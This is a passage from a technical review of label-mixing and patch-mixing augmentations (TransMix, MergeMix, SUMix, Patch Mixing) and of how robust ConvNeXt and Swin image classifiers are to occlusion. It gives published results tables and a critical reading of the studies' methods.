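Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *TransMix*, kept CutMix's rectangles and changed only the labels. When a transformer processes a mixed picture, the class token in the last layer gives each patch a share of its attention. TransMix adds up the shares inside the pasted rectangle and uses the total as the weight of the pasted image's class:

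λ = A · M

Here A is the list of attention shares, averaged over the layer's parallel attention maps, and M has a 1 for each pasted patch and a 0 for every other patch. In practice, Chen and colleagues average this weight with CutMix's weight by area. If a rectangle covers a quarter of the picture but contains only grass and receives 5% of the attention, its class gets a weight of (0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.15. The label of an empty rectangle therefore loses at most half its weight.

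TransMix adds almost no computation because the network computes the attention anyway. It raised the clean accuracy of DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7% over a training recipe that already included Mixup and CutMix. When patches were dropped, DeiT-S with TransMix did better than standard DeiT-S at every drop level, especially when more than 70% of the image was missing.

It is less clear that TransMix works by making labels more accurate. If it did, a better attention map should help more. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the attention of the network in training with that of a fully trained DeiT-S, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 80.4%, and with attention from DINO it was 80.6%. They suggest that a frozen network always produces the same map for a picture, while the changing maps of a network in training add useful variety. The OA-CutMix experiments with shuffled masks raised a similar doubt.

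Chen and colleagues also warn that the sharp edges of a pasted rectangle may attract attention regardless of what the rectangle contains. In that case, TransMix would give too much weight to rectangles that contain only scenery.

### Patch-wise training and patch-wise tests

TokenMix replaces scattered patches during training, and patch drop removes scattered patches during testing, both along the transformer's patch grid. Some of TokenMix's lead may therefore come from training on patterns similar to those in the test, just as Cutout's results in 2019 benefited from a test square the same size as the training square.

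Jin and colleagues' results help to separate familiarity from other causes. They include TransMix and two methods that choose individual patches to mix. One is *MixPro* (2023), which also bases its labels partly on attention. The other is their own method, MergeMix, which groups similar patches, uses attention to select the most important ones from one image, and pastes them into another. These are the results for DeiT-S on ImageNet:

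| Training | Clean accuracy | 50% hidden | 90% hidden | Retained at 50% | Retained at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMix | 80.36% | 73.31% | 42.44% | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| MixPro | 79.25% | 74.26% | 39.47% | 93.7% | 49.8% |
| MergeMix | 80.70% | 76.21% | 51.98% | 94.4% | 64.4% |

TransMix uses the same rectangles as CutMix, so its network gets no extra training on scattered patches. It still retained 52.8% of its accuracy with 90% of the image hidden, compared with 49.5% for CutMix. That gain must come from the labels, unless it is variation between runs.

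MergeMix did far better than the others at 90%, as expected if patch-wise training prepares a network for patch-wise tests. But it also changes the labels and trains on the unmixed images alongside the mixed ones, so the patch-wise cut may not explain the whole difference.

The CIFAR-100 results don't fit a simple explanation based on familiarity. The accuracy of the small vision transformer trained with MergeMix fell from 81.29% on complete pictures to 51.73% with half of each picture hidden, slightly worse than the network trained without mixing. With 80% hidden, its accuracy rose to 64.83%. Hiding more of a picture can't add information about the object, so the hidden squares must have interfered with the answer in some way other than removing information. Random patterns have the most borders between hidden and visible squares when half of the picture is hidden, which could explain the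 dip.

The results also depend on who runs the comparison. The MixPro paper reports that MixPro beat both TransMix and standard DeiT-S at every level of patch drop. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, MixPro beat TransMix only when 30% to 80% of patches were hidden, and was three points behind at 90%.

### SUMix on a convolutional network

Qin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SUMix*, applied a similar test to an 18-layer ResNet. SUMix adjusts the label of a mixed picture according to how closely the network's features for it resemble those for each of the original images:

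new λ = λe^(−a) ÷ [λe^(−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−b)]

Here a and b are the distances from the mixed picture's features to those of the first and second image. If the mixture looks more like the first image, a is smaller than b and the weight of the first class rises. The correction is limited because the features go through a softmax function before the distances are calculated, which keeps the distances below about 1.41. A weight of 0.75 therefore can't rise above about 0.93, even if the pasted rectangle shows only sky.

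The networks trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. SUMix raised the CutMix network's accuracy on clean images from 68.95% to 69.71%. Qin and colleagues report that it also improved accuracy when they masked patches of the test images. They found the same for three other mixing methods. SUMix also adds a second term to the loss, so the corrected labels may not explain the whole gain.

The results, which the paper gives only as curves, support the idea that better labels can also help convolutional networks with missing patches. They don't show whether CutMix itself helps, because the comparison has no network trained without mixing. They also don't show whether SUMix improved retained accuracy or mainly clean accuracy.

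### Blank squares and real occluders

A real occluder usually hides one connected part of an object, while random patch drop leaves small pieces of every part visible. If a cow's head fills six of the 196 patches, removing half of the patches at random hides the whole head only about 1.4% of the time. The argument for CutMix is that it teaches a network to manage without an object's most distinctive part, but patch drop at 50% rarely removes that part completely.

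At 90% occlusion, the chance of losing the whole head is about 52%. This may be why CutMix improved retained accuracy on ImageNet only at the highest level of occlusion. The version of patch drop that removes the most important squares first tests the argument better, because it is designed to target the object.

A black square is also easier to ignore than a textured occluder whose outline cuts through patches. Kassaw and colleagues found that CutMix during fine-tuning did not improve DeiT's accuracy on objects behind real occluders.

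Chen and colleagues tested TransMix on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unedited photographs that are difficult to classify. TransMix raised the accuracy of DeiT-S from 19.1% to 21.1%. Some of these images are difficult because of occlusion and others because of fog or other conditions, so the gain may have little to do with hidden objects.

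## Patch Mixing in ConvNeXt and Swin

The patch-drop tests only blank out parts of an image. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test by pasting in patches from other images. They concluded that vision transformers naturally ignore these patches and that convolutional networks can learn to do so. Their training method, Patch Mixing, is a form of cut-and-mix augmentation that pastes many small squares instead of one rectangle.

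The Patch Mixing study compared ConvNeXt with Swin in two sizes, Tiny (T) and Small (S). The Tiny versions are closely matched. According to the ConvNeXt paper by Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million weights and a clean accuracy of 82.1%, while Swin-T has 28.3 million weights and a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Both use the same amount of computation per image.

### Patch selectivity and three hypotheses

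Lee and colleagues call the ability to ignore foreign patches patch selectivity. They set out to test three hypotheses:

- Transformers discount foreign content more easily than convolutional networks do.
- Networks with better patch selectivity tend to do better when natural-looking occluders hide part of an object.
- Training on images with foreign patches makes a network better at ignoring them.

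They attribute the transformer's advantage to long-range attention in its early layers. They argue that in a convolutional network, information from a foreign patch spreads to neighbouring patches.

This argument fits DeiT better than Swin. Swin's first attention windows cover 28×28 pixels, the same area as ConvNeXt's first kernels. If the pasted squares are 32 pixels wide, only 4 of Swin's 64 unshifted first-stage windows lie entirely inside one square. ConvNeXt's kernel stays inside a square at only 4 of each square's 64 positions. Both networks therefore combine neighbouring squares almost everywhere from the start.

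ConvNeXt and Swin differ in how they combine neighbouring features. Swin's attention computes its weights from the content, so it can give little weight to a neighbour that doesn't match, while ConvNeXt's kernels apply the same weights whatever the content. If Swin resists foreign patches better than ConvNeXt, this difference is a more plausible reason than long-range attention.

### How Patch Mixing works

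Patch Mixing divides a 224×224 training image into a 7×7 grid of 32-pixel squares. For each batch, it draws a share r from a Beta distribution, picks that share of the 49 squares at random, and replaces them with the squares at the same positions in another image. The label assigns a weight of r to the second image's class and 1 − r to the first image's class. Label smoothing is then applied.

Suppose 14 of the 49 squares in a cow picture come from a car picture. The label is then 0.714 for "cow" and 0.286 for "car". With the usual 10% label smoothing over 1,000 classes, these values become 0.643 and 0.257.

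The pasted area has a much longer border than in CutMix. If half of the image comes from the second picture, a random pattern on this grid has a border of about 1,370 pixels on average, more than twice that of a single square box of the same area.

Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues had already mixed images this way on a 4×4 grid in 2021. Lee and colleagues write that this earlier work covered only older convolutional networks and mostly used CIFAR-10. They found that a finer grid worked better for modern convolutional networks.

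### What the baselines had already learned

The networks that Lee and colleagues call "original" had already been trained on mixed images. The standard ConvNeXt recipe includes CutMix, as does the recipe Liu and colleagues used for Swin. The study therefore measures the effect of adding grid-wise mixing to CutMix, not the effect of cut-and-mix augmentation compared with no mixing.

Lee and colleagues trained each Patch Mixing network from scratch with its original script, choosing Mixup, CutMix or Patch Mixing with equal probability and switching off random erasing. The table compares this setup with the Swin recipe described in *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors*. ConvNeXt uses the same strengths for all four standard components, and probably the same even split between Mixup and CutMix.

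| Component | Standard recipe | With Patch Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Half of the batches | A third |
| CutMix | Half of the batches | A third |
| Patch Mixing | None | A third |
| Random erasing | A quarter of the images | None |
| Label smoothing | 10% | Kept |

Adding Patch Mixing changed the training in several ways at once. The share of batches with pasted content rose from half to two thirds, and CutMix and Mixup were each used less. Lee and colleagues also removed random erasing of rectangles because, combined with Patch Mixing, it hid too much of the image and lowered accuracy. They report no network trained with neither random erasing nor Patch Mixing, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

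Removing random erasing, a close relative of Cutout, might make a network less accurate on images with plain occluders, and this would hide some of the benefit of Patch Mixing. It could also improve the network's accuracy, if random erasing had been lowering it.

The training recipes also limit what the study can show about transformers themselves. Swin and ConvNeXt were both trained with CutMix throughout, so CutMix alone can't explain a difference between them, but Swin may have benefited more from it. Showing that the ability comes with the architecture would require testing a Swin trained without any mixing.

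### Pasted, blanked and shuffled squares

In the main test, Lee and colleagues replaced 10% to 50% of the squares in ImageNet validation images with squares from other images, on a 7×7 or a 14×14 grid. Only the class of the original image counted as correct. The original Swin networks lost far less accuracy than the original ConvNeXt networks, and their lead grew with the number of pasted squares. Patch Mixing brought ConvNeXt roughly level with the original Swin but helped Swin little on average. The paper shows these results only as curves.

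Lee and colleagues interpret this as ConvNeXt learning to ignore foreign patches, as Swin already could. ConvNeXt did improve on this test, but it may not have learned to ignore the patches, because Patch Mixing, like CutMix, penalises a network that ignores the pasted content. ConvNeXt could instead have learned to weigh the two contents by area. A network that follows the split label exactly still passes the test as long as the pasted content covers less than half of the image.

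The test images also closely resemble the training images. Both contain randomly chosen squares from another photograph, and one version of the test uses the same grid as training. The gain on the finer 14×14 grid shows that ConvNeXt did not just learn one size of square, but those test images still look broadly like the training images.

Patch Mixing also helped ConvNeXt when Lee and colleagues blanked out squares, as in the patch-drop tests on DeiT. ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing beat the original ConvNeXt on grids of 7×7, 14×14 and 16×16 squares, and on the 7×7 grid it also beat the original Swin at both model sizes. Familiarity with a grid of seams could explain this, but familiarity with blank areas can't, because the Patch Mixing networks, unlike the originals, weren't trained on images with erased regions.

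In a third test, Lee and colleagues cut the images into as many as 196 tiles and shuffled them. Patch Mixing helped ConvNeXt more as the number of tiles increased, with a gain of over 20 points at the finest divisions. ConvNeXt-S with Patch Mixing was almost as accurate as the original Swin-S. The researchers infer that ConvNeXt now depends less on spatial structure. But the experiments with CutMix and FMix showed that accuracy on shuffled images also rises when a network no longer treats artificial seams as features of a class. Patch Mixing consistently helped Swin only in this shuffling test, so Swin had not already learned everything that Patch Mixing teaches.

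### Measuring patch selectivity with c-RISE

Accuracy doesn't show which parts of an image a network used, so Lee and colleagues developed c-RISE, a version of an existing method called RISE. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks and records the probability the network assigns to a chosen class for each mask. It gives high importance to pixels that are visible when the probability is high. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for both architectures.

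Ordinary RISE can also highlight a region that supports several classes at once, including that of the pasted object. To correct for this, c-RISE runs a second copy of the network in which the final layer's weights have the opposite sign, and subtracts its output:

importance of pixel p ≈ [1 ÷ (b · n)] × Σᵢ [f(x ⊙ Bᵢ) − f′(x ⊙ Bᵢ)] · Bᵢ(p)

Here x is the image, Bᵢ is one of n random masks, b is the average mask value, f is the probability the network gives the class, and f′ is the probability the copy gives it. Evidence for the class raises f and lowers f′, so the difference grows. Evidence for a competing class does the opposite.

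Patch selectivity is the importance of the squares from the original image. For the published comparison, Lee and colleagues rescaled each importance map with a softmax function and summed the importance of the pasted squares instead, so a lower score is better. They used 14,000 masks per image and five images from each of 100 classes.

| Network | 7×7 grid | 14×14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.0201 | 0.0198 |
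| ConvNeXt-T + Patch Mixing | 0.0194 | 0.0196 |
| Swin-T | 0.0196 | 0.0197 |
| Swin-T + Patch Mixing | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |

Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt-T's score, lowering it by 3.5% on the coarse grid and 1% on the fine one. The improvement seems fairly reliable, since ConvNeXt-T did better with Patch Mixing in 17 of 20 randomly sampled classes, which would be unlikely by chance.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper gives no score for a map that assigns equal importance to original and pasted squares, and because a softmax compresses differences between similar values. More seriously, the scores don't follow the accuracies. On the 14×14 grid, the original ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T differ by only 0.0001, although Swin was far more accurate on images with foreign patches. Swin-T with Patch Mixing has the same score on this grid as the original ConvNeXt-T. Either c-RISE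 fails to measure most of what makes Swin robust, or the amount of importance on pasted squares doesn't explain the difference in robustness between the two networks.

Example maps illustrate spillover more vividly. The original ConvNeXt classified a picture of an aircraft carrier with pasted squares as "carousel", while Swin and the ConvNeXt with Patch Mixing classified it correctly. But these are individual pictures that the researchers selected.

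### Three sets of occluded images

To find out whether patch selectivity helps with more natural occlusion, Lee and colleagues used three test sets, two of which they made themselves.

The Superimposed Masked Dataset (SMD) consists of ImageNet validation images with cut-out objects pasted over them. The 14 kinds of occluder include drones, skateboards, popcorn, bacteria and origami hearts. Lee and colleagues tried to choose things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that the occluder wouldn't be a possible answer, but at least one of them, a graduation cap, belongs to ImageNet's mortarboard class. A program places rotated copies of one occluder on the image until they cover about 10%, 20% or 30% of it. SMD therefore tests classifiers on foreign patches that have natural outlines instead of square ones and mostly don't contain evidence for a competing class.

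The Realistic Occlusion Dataset (ROD) contains photographs of more than 40 household objects from 16 classes, such as bananas, hammers and laptops. Each object sits on a brown table in front of a plain wall, one metre from a phone on a tripod. A red or blue wooden block or piece of cardboard moves across the view from left to right in 12 steps, and one more photograph shows the object unobstructed. ROD is the study's most direct test of real occlusion, although the occluders are plain and the setting hardly varies.

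The Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), introduced by Ruiz and colleagues (2022), contains simulated scenes in which an occluder moves sideways past an object. Classifier accuracy is lowest when the occluder is directly in front of the object.

The table gives the published accuracies. Those for NVD and ROD are top-5, meaning that an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five most probable. The SMD figures are averages over the three levels of occlusion, and the retained accuracies are calculated from them.

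| Network | Clean | SMD | Retained on SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 25.4% | 40.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T + Patch Mixing | 82.1% | 48.9% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 49.4% | 59.4% | 21.9% | 48.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S + Patch Mixing | 83.2% | 50.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 18.4% | 41.9% |
| Swin-T + Patch Mixing | 81.3% | 57.2% | 70.4% | 18.9% | 40.2% |
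| Swin-S | 83.2% | 60.4% | 72.6% | 20.5% | 44.3% |
| Swin-S + Patch Mixing | 82.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 18.2% | 48.2% |

Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt in five of the six occlusion results and left the sixth unchanged. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so the gains don't come from better classification in general. Swin improved in three results and got worse in three. Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing makes convolutional networks more robust to occlusion and does little for transformers.

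### Whether transformers handle occlusion better

Lee and colleagues answer this question with "a resounding yes", but the results in their table are less clear. Before Patch Mixing, each architecture won three of the six comparisons. Swin beat ConvNeXt by a wide margin on SMD in both sizes and by 1.5 points on ROD in the Tiny size. ConvNeXt-S beat Swin-S by 4.1 points on ROD, and ConvNeXt was ahead on NVD in both sizes, by 7.0 points in the Tiny size.

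Swin has a clear advantage where the experimenters pasted content into existing photographs, but the advantage disappears or reverses where the occluder is part of the scene. Factors other than occlusion may explain some of this difference. Top-5 accuracy on NVD is about 20%, which is so low that the simulated scenes must be difficult for other reasons too. The published averages don't include accuracy without the occluder, so retained accuracy on NVD and ROD is unknown, and ConvNeXt may just be better at recognising simulated objects.

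The table also weakens the case for a link between patch selectivity and robustness to natural occlusion. Patch Mixing brought ConvNeXt level with Swin on pasted squares, but on SMD it closed only 1.3 of the 8.9 points between ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, and 0.7 of the 11.0 points between ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S. If patch selectivity were the main reason for Swin's lead on SMD, most of that lead should have disappeared.

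One explanation is that ConvNeXt mainly learned to handle square patches with straight seams, which SMD doesn't contain. Another is that Patch Mixing teaches a network to assign foreign content to the class that content came from. An origami heart belongs to no ImageNet class, so the network has no correct class to assign it to. Both explanations could be true, and the study doesn't test either.

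The SMD results also depend on more than the covered area, probably including the number, size and overlap of the occluders. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy fell by 22 points as cover rose from 10% to 20%, but by only 2.5 points from 20% to 30%.

### How certain the smaller changes are

The SMD gains for ConvNeXt are small but unlikely to be due to sampling error. ConvNeXt-T gained between 1.0 and 1.5 points at each level of cover, and the sampling error is again about 0.2 points for each figure. The variation between training runs is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report repeated runs. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with three different random seeds, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Accuracy on occluded images may vary more.

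Swin's results on SMD don't fit the claim that only convolutional networks benefit. Swin-T gained 0.7 points on average, as much as ConvNeXt-S. At 20% cover, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T both gained 1.4 points.

ROD is much smaller. Forty objects with 12 occluded photographs each make 480 images, so ConvNeXt-T's gain of 2.2 points would correspond to about 11 images. The public release on Hugging Face, *Realistic-Occlusion-Dataset*, lists about 1,230 images. If Lee and colleagues used all of these, the gain corresponds to about 25 occluded photographs. The photographs of one object are nearly identical apart from the occluder's position, so one or two objects that the network recognises in every photograph could account for the whole gain.

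Patch Mixing raised Swin-S's accuracy on ROD by 3.9 points, a larger gain than either ConvNeXt's, but lowered its accuracy on NVD by 2.3 points. Unless these changes are noise, Patch Mixing does affect transformers, improving accuracy on one test and reducing it on another. If they are noise, ConvNeXt-T's gains of 2.2 points on ROD and 0.7 on NVD could be noise too. Averaged over the two sizes, both architectures gained 1.1 points on ROD.

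The NVD results are also inconsistent. In the main table, Swin-T improved slightly with Patch Mixing, from 18.4% to 18.9%, but the supplement describes both Swin networks as much worse with Patch Mixing at every occluder position. The supplement may use a different measure, since it compares each occluded scene with a version without the occluder, but Patch Mixing harmed Swin on that measure. One possible cause is that training no longer included random erasing.

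### Later comparisons of ConvNeXt and Swin

No independent team appears to have repeated the Patch Mixing experiments. The project page for *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* cites only a preprint and lists the training code as coming "soon", though it links to SMD and ROD. Other researchers have compared the two architectures, but without Patch Mixing.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tested ConvNeXt, Swin and the original vision transformer (ViT) alongside a newer kind of network. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, which were apparently easy, since ConvNeXt-T classified 97% of them correctly. They blanked out random squares of 16 or 8 pixels, or shuffled the image's tiles. The B columns are for the larger Base versions.

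| Test | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Half blank, 16-pixel squares | 70.1% | 91.1% | 85.1% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Half blank, 8-pixel squares | 23.9% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 58.1% | 88.4% |
| 80% blank, 16-pixel squares | 31.3% | 70.4% | 41.7% | 57.7% | 74.4% |
| 64 shuffled tiles | 63.3% | 76.6% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 80.1% |

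These results confirm that Swin is much more robust than ConvNeXt to many scattered squares, at least when the squares are blank. They also support the doubt about long-range attention, because Swin-T did better than ViT-S on every altered version even though only ViT-S can relate distant patches from the first layer.

The results with 8-pixel squares show that the squares' alignment with a model's patches matters. The squares damage most of ViT-S's 16-pixel patches only partly, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 25.9%. Swin's 4-pixel patches fit inside the squares, and its accuracy fell by less than six points. Alignment isn't sufficient, though, because ConvNeXt also starts with 4-pixel patches and its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 23.9%. Swin may benefit from combining small patches with weights that depend on content.

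The gap between the architectures also depends on model size. With half of the 16-pixel squares blank, Swin-T led ConvNeXt-T by 21 points, but Swin-B led ConvNeXt-B by only 4.5. When Malik and colleagues instead removed the half of the squares that mattered most, as estimated from DINO's attention, Swin-T led ConvNeXt-T by only 2 points, with 90.2% against 88.2%. This test hides more of the object and in a less scattered pattern, so it is closer to ordinary occlusion.

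ConvNeXt did better than Swin in other tests, so Swin's advantage with scattered squares is not part of a general advantage in robustness. ConvNeXt was more robust when Malik and colleagues removed a share of pixels that rose gradually from one side of the image to the other. It also did better on objects with random new backgrounds, which Lee and colleagues did not test. ConvNeXt-T scored 88.1% and Swin-T 86.2%, and ConvNeXt led by about two points in the larger sizes too. The ConvNeXt paper reports the same pattern for images with noise, blur and similar distortions, where the mean corruption error was 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 62.0 for Swin-T.

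A convolutional network can also match a transformer's robustness to missing patches without Patch Mixing. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) compares ViT with RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large kernels. Both did far better than typical convolutional networks with half of the image missing. RepLKNet gradually overtook ViT as more patches were removed, and it did noticeably better than ViT when the missing patches came from the object. RepLKNet has no attention, so this kind of robustness doesn't require it.

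The best available comparison on real occluders does not include ConvNeXt. On IRUO, Kassaw and colleagues found that accuracy fell at about the same rate for all the networks they tested as more of the object was hidden. Swin was more accurate than the convolutional ResNeXt on occluded objects, but most of that lead was also present when nothing was hidden.
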